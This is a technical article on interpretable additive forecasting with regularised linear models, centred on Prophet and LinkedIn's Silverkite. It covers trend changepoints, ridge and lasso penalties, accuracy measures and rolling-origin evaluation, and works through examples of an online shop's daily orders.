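# Interpretable additive forecasting with regularised linear models

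## Forecasting a series as a sum of parts

A time series is a quantity recorded at successive times, such as a shop's daily orders or a website's hourly traffic. An additive model forecasts a series by estimating a few separate components (a long-run trend, a weekly pattern, the effect of public holidays and so on) and adding them up. The methods described here put the components into one linear regression and fit it with a penalty on large coefficients (regularisation), which limits how much the model fits noise. The two main designs are Prophet, which Facebook released as free software in 2017, and Silverkite, which a team at LinkedIn described in 2021 and distributes in its Greykite library.

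Because the forecast is a sum, an analyst can plot what each component adds on any date and inspect every coefficient. Forecasts from the usual alternatives, neural networks and large collections of decision trees, do not automatically split into readable parts.

### Why planners ask what drives the number

A business forecast is an estimate of a future quantity that a decision depends on. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online forecasting textbook, distinguishes forecasts from goals, which are what a company would like to happen, and from plans, which are the actions needed to make the forecast match the goal. Companies often confuse the three. If a company staffs its warehouse for a sales target of 2,000 orders a day as though the target were a forecast, it hires people for orders it has no reason to expect. The decision also determines how far ahead to forecast. Staff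 rotas and delivery runs need short-term forecasts, machinery and recruitment need medium-term ones, and strategy needs long-term ones.

A forecast number alone is rarely enough to make a decision. *Greykite* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, lists questions that users want answered before they trust a forecast: whether it includes the latest product launch, how the coming holiday will affect it, why it has changed since last time, and what would happen if the economy recovered slowly. LinkedIn had previously relied on rule-based spreadsheets, simple regressions and expert opinion, which were often accurate but hard to check over time and very hard to extend to more metrics.

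Facebook wanted a readable model for a different reason. Taylor and Letham (2017) introduced Prophet in *Forecasting at Scale*. They observed that more good forecasts were needed than skilled people could produce, while fully automatic methods were brittle and gave analysts no way to use what they knew about the business. They wanted a model that people with no training in time series could correct by hand, so its parameters had to be easy to understand.

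### The general equation

An additive model in its full form reads

$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + a(t) + r(t) + e(t)$$

where $y(t)$ is the value on date $t$. The trend $g(t)$ carries slow growth or decline. Seasonality $s(t)$ covers patterns that repeat with a fixed period, such as a week or a year. The term $h(t)$ holds the effects of holidays and other dated events. Recent values of the series itself enter through $a(t)$, a technique with the name autoregression, and outside variables such as advertising spend enter through $r(t)$. The error $e(t)$ is whatever remains.

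Prophet's original equation has only trend, seasonality, holiday and error terms, with time as the sole input. Hosseini and colleagues add recent values of the series, outside variables and interactions between components. The interactions let the hourly pattern differ between weekdays and weekends.

A linear model computes all of this from a table. The table has one row per date and one column per feature, a feature being any number that the forecaster can work out for that date. The forecast for a row is

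$$\hat y(t) = b_0 + b_1 x_1(t) + b_2 x_2(t) + \dots + b_p x_p(t)$$

where $x_1(t)$ to $x_p(t)$ are the entries in the row and $b_1$ to $b_p$ are coefficients that stay the same in every row. A component is a group of columns multiplied by their coefficients. To fit the model, the software searches for coefficients that bring the sums close to the recorded values on past dates. To forecast, it fills in the row for a future date and applies the same coefficients.

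Suppose an online shop has recorded its orders on days 0 to 699. The trend starts at 1,000 orders on day 0 and grows by 2 a day until day 400, when growth falls to 0.5 a day. Saturdays run 150 orders lower than other days and public holidays 300 lower. Day 0 is a Thursday, so the Saturdays are days 2, 9, 16 and so on. Five columns are enough to describe the series:

| Day | Constant | Day number | Days past 400 | Saturday | Holiday | Sum |
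|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coefficient* | *1,000* | *2* | *−1.5* | *−150* | *−300* | |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 854 |
| 401 | 1 | 401 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,650.5 |
| 699 | 1 | 699 | 299 | 0 | 0 | 1,949.5 |
| 730 | 1 | 730 | 330 | 1 | 1 | 1,515 |

The "days past 400" column is zero up to day 400 and then increases by one each day. Its coefficient of −1.5 is the change in slope, from 2 to 0.5. Day 400 is a changepoint, a date at which the slope of the trend may change.

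Day 730 is both a Saturday and a public holiday. Its trend is 1,000 + 2 × 730 − 1.5 × 330 = 1,965, and the forecast is 1,965 − 150 − 300 = 1,515. A manager who saw only the total would find it more than 400 below the level of day 699 and might be alarmed. The components show that the underlying level has risen slightly and that the calendar accounts for the whole drop, so the shop should cut shifts for one day and leave its hiring unchanged. They also show that slower growth has lowered the forecast by 495 orders, more than the Saturday and the holiday combined, since the trend on day 730 would have been 2,460 if growth had stayed at 2 a day.

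The model is linear in its coefficients. A column can hold any function of the date, including a square root or a sine wave, so the weighted sum can curve over time. Prophet's option for growth that levels off at a ceiling is not linear in this sense, because the growth rate sits inside an exponential and no single column can represent it. Prophet still adds the seasonal and holiday effects to this growth trend.

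The plain sum also subtracts 150 orders for a Saturday whether the shop sells 1,000 a day or 2,000. When effects grow with the level of the series, forecasters usually fit its logarithm, since adding logarithms multiplies the original values. A Saturday coefficient of −0.1 on the log scale multiplies orders by about 0.905, a fall of about 9.5% at any level.

### Curve-fitting compared with ARIMA and exponential smoothing

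OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter in the same textbook, describes ARIMA and exponential smoothing as the two most widely used approaches to time series forecasting. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models how each value depends on the ones before it. The forecaster first subtracts earlier values from later ones until trend and seasonality are gone, then regresses what is left on its own past values and on past forecast errors. For the shop's orders, the natural first step is to subtract the value from the same weekday a week earlier. From day 407 onwards, every ordinary day then gives 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, Saturdays included, while a holiday appears as a drop of about 300 followed by a rise of about 300 seven days later. The resulting model can forecast well, but none of its coefficients stands for "Saturday". Exponential smoothing is closer to an additive model because it keeps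 running estimates of the level, slope and seasonal pattern. It revises them after each observation, giving older observations less and less weight. Every linear exponential smoothing model is a special case of ARIMA, but the non-linear ones have no ARIMA counterpart.

Taylor and Letham describe Prophet as curve-fitting because it draws a curve through the history and ignores the dependence between neighbouring days. They accept that this gives up "some important inferential advantages" of a generative model such as ARIMA, which specifies how each value arises from the past. For example, if orders ran 80 above the curve every day last week, a pure curve-fitter could respond only by bending its curve, whereas ARIMA would normally carry part of the 80 into tomorrow's forecast. In return, they say, Prophet handles several seasonal periods and different kinds of trend; it needs neither regular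 spacing nor filled-in gaps; it fits fast enough for an analyst to try many versions in one sitting; and its parameters have meanings that the analyst can use to impose assumptions. Hosseini and colleagues argue that ARIMA is hard for business users to read and handles seasonal patterns that change shape badly, that exponential smoothing cannot include outside variables, and that Prophet forecasts poorly at short horizons because it has no built-in autoregression. They were presenting a rival tool, but their criticism of Prophet follows from its equation, which has no term for recent values.

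### From structural models to Silverkite

Splitting a series into components is much older than either library. Taylor and Letham take their equation from the structural time-series models that the econometricians Harvey and Peters published in 1990. In the usual version of those models, which statisticians call a state-space model, the level, slope and seasonal pattern are hidden quantities that change slightly at random from one date to the next, and the fitting procedure estimates them at each date from the data. Cloudera Fast Forward's *Structural Time Series*, a report for practitioners, uses "structural" more loosely, for any model that splits a series into components. By that definition, Prophet is also a structural model.

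The second ancestor is the generalised additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani set out in 1986. They replaced the terms of a linear regression with smooth functions of the predictors, so that the effect of each predictor could follow a curve. Prophet is close to such a model with time as its only predictor and several functions of time as its components. Facebook released it for Python and R in February 2017. In the launch post, *Prophet*, Taylor and Letham (2017) recommended it for hourly, daily or weekly data with at least a few months (preferably a year) of history, strong weekly and yearly patterns, and holidays known in advance.

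LinkedIn's team introduced Silverkite in *A flexible forecasting model for production systems* (2021). It keeps Prophet's components and restores much of what curve-fitting had dropped by adding columns for recent values and outside variables. It also lets the seasonal pattern change at chosen dates. Silverkite is simpler to fit because it builds the feature columns first and passes them to a standard penalised regression, whereas Prophet estimates its parameters in a Bayesian framework. By 2022 LinkedIn was using the library for more than twenty purposes, from revenue targets to server capacity. Prophet's design is also used in commercial planning software. Infor's *Auto PROPHET* documents a version with a piecewise linear trend, seasonal terms and holiday windows that runs in under a second, compared with three to five seconds for Prophet in Python.

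### Measuring accuracy

A forecast's horizon is the number of steps ahead it predicts. A forecast for day 730 made at the end of day 699 has a horizon of 31 days. Taylor and Letham typically worked with horizons of 30, 90, 180 or 365 days, and LinkedIn's ranged from 15 minutes to over a year. Accuracy at one horizon is a poor guide to accuracy at another, since a model that closely follows last week's data may forecast tomorrow well and next spring badly.

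Hewamalage and colleagues stress that testing a forecaster is harder than testing an ordinary regression, because observations depend on one another and the process behind them shifts. Holding back a random sample of dates would train the model on the days on either side of each test day. The simplest valid test fits the model on everything up to one date and scores it on what follows. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that, with this "fixed origin" design, an outlier or a sudden shift in the test period can make a poor model look better than a good one.

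Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from successive dates, each time using only the data available then, and averages the errors. For a 30-day horizon, the shop could fit its model on days 0 to 609 and forecast days 610 to 639, then fit on days 0 to 624 and forecast days 625 to 654, and continue in steps of 15 days until the fifth test period ends on day 699. The training data can grow with each step, as here, or keep a fixed length and move forward.

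Recommendations differ on how closely to space the origins. Hosseini and colleagues recommend moving one step at a time where computing allows. Taylor and Letham warn that forecasts from neighbouring dates have nearly identical errors, and they space theirs half a horizon apart, the rule behind the 15 days above. The two positions are compatible as long as 365 overlapping tests are not treated as 365 independent ones. For daily data, Hosseini and colleagues also want test periods that cover at least a year and, ideally, at least two years of training data before the first test period. The shop's 700 days are too few to meet that standard.

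Even a careful rolling test can't warn of an abrupt change that comes after the test period. Suppose the shop had forecast day 430 at the end of day 390. Growth had always been 2 orders a day, so the trend forecast would have been 1,860, while the true trend was 1,815. Earlier test errors could not have revealed that 45-order gap. Taylor and Letham call error estimates of this kind "essentially useless" when the process changes abruptly. The test can also unintentionally make a model look more accurate than it is. If an analyst finds the changepoint at day 400 by looking at the whole history, then uses it in a test that starts from day 390, the model has information from the future.

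Each test needs a score. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, in orders. It cannot be compared across series of different sizes, so forecasters often divide each miss by the actual value, which gives the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\frac{|y(T+k)-\hat y(T+k)|}{|y(T+k)|}$$

Here $T$ is the last day of training data and $H$ is the number of days forecast. Taylor and Letham prefer MAPE because people understand percentages. But MAPE divides each error by the actual value, so a miss of 100 orders counts as 5% on a day with 2,000 orders and 20% on a day with 500, and the measure is undefined on a day with none. In the LinkedIn team's 2021 comparison, the average MAPE of all three methods was above 40%, largely because one dataset, on air pollution in Beijing, had values close to zero. The team switched to a different measure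 in its 2022 paper.

That measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Hyndman, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, a 2006 paper written with Anne Koehler, proposed it as the standard after finding that the measures in common use could become infinite or undefined in ordinary situations. MASE divides the forecast's MAE by the MAE that a naive repeat forecast makes on the training data:

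$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}|y(T+k)-\hat y(T+k)|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m}^{n-1}|y(t)-y(t-m)|}$$

The training data has $n$ days, numbered from 0, and $m$ is the length of the season. Hosseini and colleagues set $m$ to 7 for daily data, so the naive forecast repeats the value from a week before. They use 24 for hourly data and 12 for monthly data.

The shop's forecasts for days 700 to 703 are 1,950, 1,950.5, 1,801 and 1,951.5. If actual orders are 1,980, 1,930, 1,761 and 1,981, the misses are 30, 20.5, 40 and 29.5, which average 30. If repeating last week's value missed by 50 orders on average over days 7 to 699, the MASE is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. The MAPE for the same four days is about 1.6%, which sounds excellent but doesn't measure how hard the series was to forecast.

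A MASE below 1 means that the forecast's average error was smaller than the naive method's error on the training data. The denominator is always based on values one season apart, which is seven days for daily data, even when the forecast reaches 30 days ahead. A 30-day forecast can therefore score 1.2 and still beat a naive forecast over the same 30 days, so a fair comparison also scores the naive method over that period.

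## Fitting the coefficients with a penalty

The usual way to fit a linear model is ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on past dates. The shop could rely on it with five columns and 700 days of orders, but real models have many more columns. The worked example in *A flexible forecasting model for production systems*, an hourly forecast of bike rentals in Washington DC, has 60 sine and cosine columns for yearly, weekly and daily patterns, plus columns for changepoints, holidays, weather and recent values.

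### Overlapping columns

Let $X$ be the table of columns, $y$ the list of recorded values and $b$ the list of coefficients. Least squares has the solution

$$\hat b = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The inverse exists only if no column is an exact weighted sum of the others, and a forecasting table can easily violate that condition. On daily data, three pairs of sine and cosine columns with a weekly period can reproduce any weekly pattern, because six columns and a constant can match any seven daily values. LinkedIn's *Custom Parameters*, a page of the Greykite documentation, lists day-of-week columns to use alongside them. A model with both sets describes the same weekly pattern twice, so infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit the history equally well.

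Columns that nearly duplicate each other also make coefficients hard to estimate. Suppose the shop does not know exactly when growth slowed, and includes both a "days past 400" and a "days past 410" column. Over 700 days their correlation is 0.9995. The true coefficients are −1.5 and 0, but −0.5 and −1 produce a trend that stays within 10 orders of the true one. If daily orders vary randomly with a standard deviation of 40, the estimated slope change has a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of about 0.03 when only the correct column is included. With both columns, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.6.

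A spare column harms the forecast most when its slope change is near the end of the history. If the table allows a slope change on day 690, only the last nine days determine the final slope. With the same noise, the standard error of that slope is about 2.4 orders a day, which adds up to a standard error of nearly 100 orders in the forecast for day 730. Least squares will bend the line to fit those nine days if doing so lowers the squared error at all. A penalty adds a term for each bend to the quantity being minimised.

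### Ridge and lasso

Ridge regression adds the squared coefficients to the fitting criterion:

$$\sum_t \big(y(t)-\hat y(t)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j b_j^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\hat b = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Forecasters usually leave the constant unpenalised by changing its diagonal entry to zero. For any positive $\lambda$ the inverse now exists even if columns duplicate each other, and ridge divides the effect evenly between two identical columns. That makes the fit stable, though it complicates the reading of individual coefficients.

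The lasso penalises absolute values instead:

$$\sum_t \big(y(t)-\hat y(t)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |b_j|$$

No general formula gives the solution, so software finds it iteratively, often by adjusting one coefficient at a time. The one-variable case does have a formula, and the problem reduces to that case when the columns are orthonormal, meaning that the squared entries of each column add up to 1 and the products of matching entries in any two columns add up to 0. The least-squares estimate for column $j$ is then $z_j = \sum_t x_j(t)\,y(t)$, and the sum of squared errors equals a constant plus $\sum_j (z_j-b_j)^2$. Each coefficient can therefore be found separately by minimising $(z-b)^2+\lambda|b|$.

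For a positive $b$, the squared term falls at a rate of $2(z-b)$ as $b$ rises, while the penalty rises at a rate of $\lambda$. The two balance at $b = z-\lambda/2$. If $z$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the penalty outweighs the gain from the very first step and the best value is zero. Negative estimates work the same way, which gives the soft-threshold rule:

$$\hat b = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max\!\big(|z|-\lambda/2,\;0\big)$$

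Ridge gives $z/(1+\lambda)$ in the same setting. This estimate never reaches zero because, as the notes *Bayesian Regression* explain, a squared penalty is flat at zero, so a tiny coefficient adds almost nothing to the penalty.

For two orthonormal columns with unpenalised estimates of 1.5 and 0.1, a penalty of 0.4 times the sum of the absolute coefficients gives a threshold of 0.2, so the lasso estimates are 1.3 and 0. The lasso removes the small coefficient, which may be noise, but it also shrinks the large one by 0.2.

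The adaptive lasso, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, reduces that side effect by giving each coefficient its own weight in the penalty, $\lambda\sum_j w_j|b_j|$. A common weight is one over the absolute value of the raw estimate. For raw estimates of 1.5 and 0.1, the weights are 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 and 1/0.1 = 10, and the thresholds become 0.13 and 2. The large coefficient falls only to 1.37, and the small one is still zero.

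| Method | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Ridge, $\lambda$ = 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Lasso, $\lambda$ = 0.4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Adaptive lasso, $\lambda$ = 0.4 | 1.37 | 0 |

The LinkedIn team uses the adaptive lasso to select changepoints. This method sets the penalty on each coefficient from an initial estimate, so a real effect whose initial estimate happens to be near zero gets a very large penalty and is dropped from the model. Least-squares initial estimates are also erratic when columns overlap, so the team lets the user choose how to compute them.

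### Prophet's priors as penalties

Prophet's documentation uses the word "prior" where a regression textbook would use "penalty". A prior is a probability distribution over a parameter's plausible values before anyone sees the data. Taylor and Letham give each slope change a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, and each seasonal or holiday coefficient a normal prior centred on zero. Prophet then searches for the maximum a posteriori estimate, the set of parameter values with the highest probability density given the priors and the data.

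With a linear trend, this procedure is a penalised regression. Write $k$ for the initial slope, $m$ for the starting level and $\delta_j$ for the slope change at changepoint $c_j$. Prophet's trend formula rearranges to

$$g(t) = m + kt + \sum_j \delta_j \max(0,\, t-c_j)$$

so each $\delta_j$ is the coefficient of a "days past $c_j$" column like the shop's. Now let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$, the Laplace prior scale $\tau$, and the normal prior variance $v$. An error of $e$ contributes $e^2/2\sigma^2$ to the negative logarithm of the density, a slope change contributes $|\delta|/\tau$, and a seasonal coefficient $\beta$ contributes $\beta^2/2v$. Maximising the density means minimising their sum. Multiplying through by $2\sigma^2$ gives

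$$\sum_t \big(y(t)-\hat y(t)\big)^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau}\sum_j|\delta_j| + \frac{\sigma^2}{v}\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

This is a lasso penalty of $2\sigma^2/\tau$ on the slope changes and a ridge penalty of $\sigma^2/v$ on everything seasonal. The ridge penalty can also be justified without a prior. For a single orthonormal column with true coefficient $\beta$, the ridge estimate has the smallest expected squared error when $\lambda = \sigma^2/\beta^2$, so the best $\lambda$ is larger when the data are noisier or the effect is smaller.

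The equivalence has limits. Prophet estimates the noise level along with the other parameters, so the criterion above describes its coefficients at the estimated noise level. The copy of Prophet's model code in the docs.rs documentation for *augurs-prophet 0.4.2*, a Rust version, also has normal priors with a standard deviation of 5 on the initial slope and level, which add a very small ridge penalty. If the user makes seasonality multiplicative, the model is no longer linear, because the code multiplies the trend by the seasonal coefficients.

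Prophet's default settings barely shrink the seasonal coefficients. RubyDoc.info's *Prophet::Forecaster*, which documents a Ruby version, lists a scale of 0.05 for slope changes and 10 for seasonality and holidays. Prophet applies these scales after dividing the series by its largest absolute value. The shop's largest value is about 2,000 orders, so noise of 40 becomes 0.02 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.0004. The lasso penalty on slope changes is then 2 × 0.0004 / 0.05 = 0.016. The ridge penalty on seasonality is 0.0004 / 100 = 0.000004, compared with a sum of squares of about 350 for a sine column over 700 days.

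Prophet therefore fits seasonal and holiday effects almost exactly as least squares would, and the penalty substantially affects only the slope changes. If a holiday occurs only once in the history, its coefficient absorbs all of that day's error, including noise. An analyst who wants to shrink these effects has to reduce the scale from 10 by a large factor.

By default, Silverkite fits its coefficients by ridge regression, using the Python library scikit-learn. One value of $\lambda$ applies to every feature column, whereas Prophet has separate scales for slope changes, seasonal patterns and holidays. Taylor and Letham note that the initial growth rate is unaffected as $\tau$ approaches zero, so Prophet's trend becomes a single straight line. Silverkite's ridge penalty, by contrast, also applies to the growth column, so a very strong penalty would flatten the trend.

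Ridge has a closed-form solution, whereas Prophet relies on Stan, a language for statistical models, and on L-BFGS, an optimiser that moves towards the maximum in steps. L-BFGS assumes a smooth function, but the Laplace prior has a sharp corner at zero, so unneeded slope changes usually end up very close to zero instead of exactly on it. Silverkite gets exact zeros in an earlier step, when it selects changepoints with the adaptive lasso. It then discards those estimates and refits the chosen columns with ridge. Prophet's method is slower, but Stan can also sample the full range of plausible parameter values when an analyst wants to know how uncertain they are.

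### Mixing penalties in one model

Apart from the tiny penalties on its initial slope and level, Prophet's criterion has three groups of columns. The constant and initial slope form a group $X_0$ with no penalty, the slope changes a group $X_1$ with a lasso penalty, and the seasonal and holiday columns a group $X_2$ with a ridge penalty:

$$\|y - X_0b_0 - X_1b_1 - X_2b_2\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j|b_{1j}| + \lambda_2\sum_j b_{2j}^2$$

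The double bars with a square denote a sum of squares. Standard lasso software applies one kind of penalty to every column. LinkedIn's *A flexible forecasting model for production systems* shows in its appendix how to reduce the mixed problem to a form that such software can solve.

Suppose first that someone has already fixed the lasso coefficients $b_1$. What remains to be explained is $r = y - X_1b_1$, and the other two groups have to fit it. That is a ridge problem with a known solution. Put $X_0$ and $X_2$ side by side in one table $X_{02}$, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with zeros for the unpenalised columns and ones for the ridge columns. The fitted values are $Hr$, where

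$$H = X_{02}\,(X_{02}^\top X_{02} + \lambda_2 D)^{-1}X_{02}^\top$$

Putting this solution back into the criterion eliminates $b_0$ and $b_2$ and leaves a problem in $b_1$ alone:

$$(y-X_1b_1)^\top(I-H)(y-X_1b_1) + \lambda_1\sum_j|b_{1j}|$$

Without a ridge penalty, $H$ is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Multiplying by $I-H$ then replaces $y$ and every lasso column with its residuals from a regression on the unpenalised columns. If the constant is the only unpenalised column, this subtracts the mean. An ordinary lasso on the residuals gives $b_1$, and one more regression recovers the other coefficients.

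When $\lambda_2$ is positive, the appendix's last step is wrong. It still multiplies $y$ and $X_1$ by $I-H$, which squares $I-H$ in the criterion and drops the term $\lambda_2\sum_j b_{2j}^2$. In a direction where the ridge columns absorb half of the residual, the correct criterion includes half of the squared residual, but the published one includes only a quarter. Multiplying by the matrix square root $(I-H)^{1/2}$ instead gives the exact answer.

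Adding artificial rows to the data gives the same answer more simply. For each ridge column, the forecaster appends a row with a target of 0, an entry of $\sqrt{\lambda_2}$ in that column and zeros elsewhere. The squared error on each new row equals that column's ridge penalty, so the enlarged table has only unpenalised and lasso columns, and plain projection works.

The error does not affect LinkedIn's changepoint search, which penalises only the slope changes. The team adds that running an off-the-shelf lasso on every column loses little in practice. Penalising the initial slope can make the lasso place a false changepoint at the start of the series to account for the growth, but barring changepoints near the start prevents this.

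Off-the-shelf software can also fit the adaptive lasso. The forecaster divides each column by its weight, runs the ordinary lasso and divides each coefficient by the same weight. This works because a column's scale determines how heavily the lasso penalises its coefficient.

### Putting columns on a common scale

If the shop measures time in years instead of days, the slope change of −1.5 becomes −547.5, but the least-squares forecast stays the same. Ridge penalises the square of each coefficient, so the same slope change now adds 133,225 times as much to the penalty, and a penalty strength that barely affected it before could shrink it almost to zero. Even with time in days, the Saturday effect of −150 adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty as the slope change of −1.5, although the slope change lowers the trend by 448.5 orders by day 699.

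Similarly, columns of recent values have entries in the thousands of orders and coefficients that are usually below 1. These coefficients add almost nothing to the penalty, while the coefficients for calendar effects in raw units add a lot.

The common remedy is to subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. LinkedIn offers this method and three others that divide by the column's range. It recommends rescaling when columns differ in magnitude, but the documented default leaves them unchanged. Prophet adds a time index and scales the series before fitting, according to the *setup_dataframe* page of its R documentation. According to the manual distributed by the R Project, Prophet also standardises any outside variable unless the variable takes only two values.

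There is a case for leaving zero-or-one columns unstandardised, because the penalty then shrinks the estimates for rarer events more, and those estimates rest on fewer days. Suppose 20 of the shop's 700 days are public holidays and 100 are Saturdays, and a ridge penalty of 20 applies to the raw columns. Ignoring the overlap between them, the holiday estimate shrinks from −300 to about −148, and the Saturday estimate from −150 to about −122. If the forecaster standardises both columns, the same penalty shrinks each estimate by under 3%. Standardising stops the shrinkage from depending on the columns' units, but it also removes the extra shrinkage for rare events.

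### How strong a penalty

A direct way to choose $\lambda$ is to try a range of values and keep the one with the lowest error in a rolling-origin evaluation. The data used to choose $\lambda$ cannot also give a fair measure of accuracy, so each test period needs a separate validation period before it. The shop could fit a model for each value on days 0 to 639, compare the forecasts for days 640 to 669, refit the best model on days 0 to 669 and score it on days 670 to 699.

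The LinkedIn team set up its 2021 comparison this way, with 16 test periods 25 days apart. To save time, it used only one validation period for each test period, the same length as the forecast horizon. At the one-day horizon, any choice between settings was therefore based on the error from a single day.

By default, Silverkite tries 30 penalties between 0.00001 and 100,000 with a scikit-learn routine. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeCV*, the routine uses leave-one-out cross-validation unless the user specifies another method, so it predicts each date from a fit to all the others, including later ones. If orders run 80 above the curve for a week, a trend that bends to follow six of those days will also predict the seventh well, though the bend may not help predict orders a month ahead. Leave-one-out therefore tends to favour penalties that are too weak for forecasting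 when neighbouring errors are similar. A forecaster can avoid this by listing single penalties as alternatives in Greykite's grid search, which uses rolling windows.

Taylor and Letham doubted that a history usually contains enough information to choose the penalties by cross-validation. They recommended default values that suit most problems, which an analyst can adjust when the fit looks wrong. At long horizons, the small number of possible tests supports their view. In a copy of Prophet's diagnostics notebook on notebook.community, eight years of daily data yield only 11 one-year forecasts, and consecutive ones overlap by half. According to the notebook, a yearly pattern also requires at least a year of training data. The shop would therefore need 730 days of data for its first test of a one-year forecast, and it has 700.

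Later documentation is less sceptical of automated tuning. Facebook's *trend changepoints* still suggests adjusting the slope-change scale by eye, such as raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 for a more flexible trend, but refers users who need full automation to cross-validation. *Advanced forecast model configuration*, from the monitoring software maker Grafana, suggests searching between 0.001 and 0.5. It warns that too small a value makes the model treat real trend changes as noise, while too large a value can let the trend absorb the yearly pattern.

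LinkedIn's bike-rental example sets its changepoint penalty by a rule of thumb. Under the soft-threshold rule, there is a smallest penalty that sets every coefficient to zero. In the two-column example it is 3, because the larger raw estimate is 1.5. The team computed the equivalent value for the bike data and used a thousandth of it because this gave a moderate number of changepoints.

This doubt applies less to short horizons than to long ones. After a year of training data, the shop has 335 days left, which allows 47 separate one-week tests, enough to distinguish a good penalty from a bad one. The penalty that does best in these tests may still be wrong for a forecast a year ahead. A slope error of 0.5 orders a day puts the forecast off by 3.5 orders after a week, too few to notice against noise of 40, and by about 180 after a year.

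## Trend and changepoints

Weekly and holiday effects repeat values already in the history, but a growing trend must be extrapolated beyond them. A small error in the trend's final slope therefore grows with each day of the forecast.

### Building the trend from hinge columns

The shop's "days past 400" column is a hinge column, whose entry on day $t$ is $\max(0,\,t-c)$ for a changepoint $c$. A hinge equals zero at its changepoint, so adding it changes the slope there without making the line jump. The slope on any date is the initial slope plus the coefficients of all the hinges that have started. If the shop's growth increased by 1 order a day on day 600, a second hinge with a coefficient of 1 would give slopes of 2, then 0.5, then 1.5.

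Taylor and Letham write Prophet's trend differently, with a slope and an offset that both change at each changepoint:

$$g(t) = \big(k + a(t)^\top\delta\big)\,t + \big(m + a(t)^\top\gamma\big)$$

Here $k$ is the initial slope, $m$ the starting level and $\delta$ the list of slope changes. The list $a(t)$ has a one for every changepoint that has passed and a zero for the rest. The offset correction $\gamma$ is needed because the new slope multiplies the whole day number, not just the days since the change. Without it, the shop's trend on day 400 would drop from 1,000 + 2 × 400 = 1,800 to 1,000 + 0.5 × 400 = 1,200. Prophet sets each correction to $\gamma_j = -c_j\delta_j$, which is −400 × −1.5 = 600 for the shop. From day 400 the trend is then 1,600 + 0.5$t$, or 1,965 on day 730, the same value the hinge column gives.

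A single straight line fitted by least squares to all 700 days has a slope of about 1.4, between the early and later slopes. It therefore forecasts about 2,140 orders for day 730, which is better than the 2,460 from extending the early slope but still some 175 too high.

The same bent line can also be written with one column per segment, as in *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis* (Abdikhadir, 2025). The shop's two trend coefficients would then be the slopes themselves, 2 and 0.5. Least squares gives the same forecast in either form, but a penalised fit does not. Shrinking a slope of 0.5 towards zero favours a flat trend after day 400, whereas shrinking a slope change of −1.5 towards zero favours growth that continues as before. Prophet and Silverkite's changepoint search both penalise the slope changes.

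Silverkite can also model curved growth by replacing $t$ with a function $f(t)$, such as a square root or a square. Each hinge then becomes $f(t)-f(c)$ after the changepoint $c$. Its automatic search uses straight lines, which LinkedIn's team found to be a good starting point for most applications.

A sum of hinges is continuous, so a hinge trend cannot jump. If a price rise cut orders by 200 overnight, the trend's slope would have to drop sharply and then recover by the same amount a day later. With candidate dates three weeks apart, the trend would instead spread the drop over weeks. A column that is zero before the price rise and one after it models the drop with a single coefficient.

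### Prophet's automatic selection

Analysts rarely know every date on which growth changed, so both libraries start from many candidate dates and penalise their use. By default, Prophet spaces 25 candidates evenly over the first 80% of the history. For the shop, the candidates are about 22 days apart and end around day 559, and one falls about two days after the true changepoint. Bending the trend on day 402 instead of day 400 shifts its later values by only 3 orders, so the coarse spacing causes little error.

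All 25 hinge columns enter the same fit as the seasonal and holiday columns. The lasso-type penalty leaves most of the bends too slight to see on a chart. When the trend looks too stiff or too flexible, Facebook recommends adjusting that penalty instead of the number of candidates. An analyst can also change the 80% limit.

### Silverkite's automatic selection

Silverkite chooses its changepoints before fitting the forecasting model. The procedure in *A flexible forecasting model for production systems* begins by averaging the series over longer periods, such as weeks, so that a brief dip does not look like a change in growth. Each weekly average of the shop's orders includes one Saturday, so the Saturday effect is the same every week. Averaging also shrinks a one-day holiday drop from 300 to 43, and the standard deviation of random noise from 40 to about 15.

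The software then lays a fine, even grid of candidate changepoints over the history, so that every true changepoint has a candidate close by. It removes the candidates in a final period that the user chooses. It next regresses the averaged series on a growth column, a hinge for each remaining candidate, and sine and cosine columns for the yearly pattern. Weekly averaging cannot remove a yearly cycle, so without the sine and cosine columns an upturn every spring could be mistaken for a change in slope. The yearly pattern may change over a long history, so the team suggests letting it take a new shape about every two years.

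The adaptive lasso then removes most of the hinges, and the last step thins out changepoints that are too close together. The software works through each cluster in date order and, when two neighbours are closer than a set minimum distance, drops the one with the smaller slope change. After each removal it checks whether it can restore a changepoint it dropped earlier. Suppose the minimum distance is 30 days and the search has found slope changes of 0.2 on day 380, 0.5 on day 400 and 1.0 on day 420. The software drops day 380 because its change is smaller than day 400's, then drops day 400 because its change is smaller than day 420's. Days 380 and 420 are 40 days apart, so it restores day 380. The rule keeps as many changepoints as the spacing allows, even though here that means restoring the smallest of the three.

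The bike-rental data are hourly counts from 2011 to 2019. The team placed a candidate changepoint every 15 days, with none in the last 30 days, for a total of more than 200. The search used three-day averages and 15 pairs of yearly sine and cosine columns. The resulting trend rises for most of the period and declines slightly at the end, in line with a 365-day moving average that turns down in late 2017.

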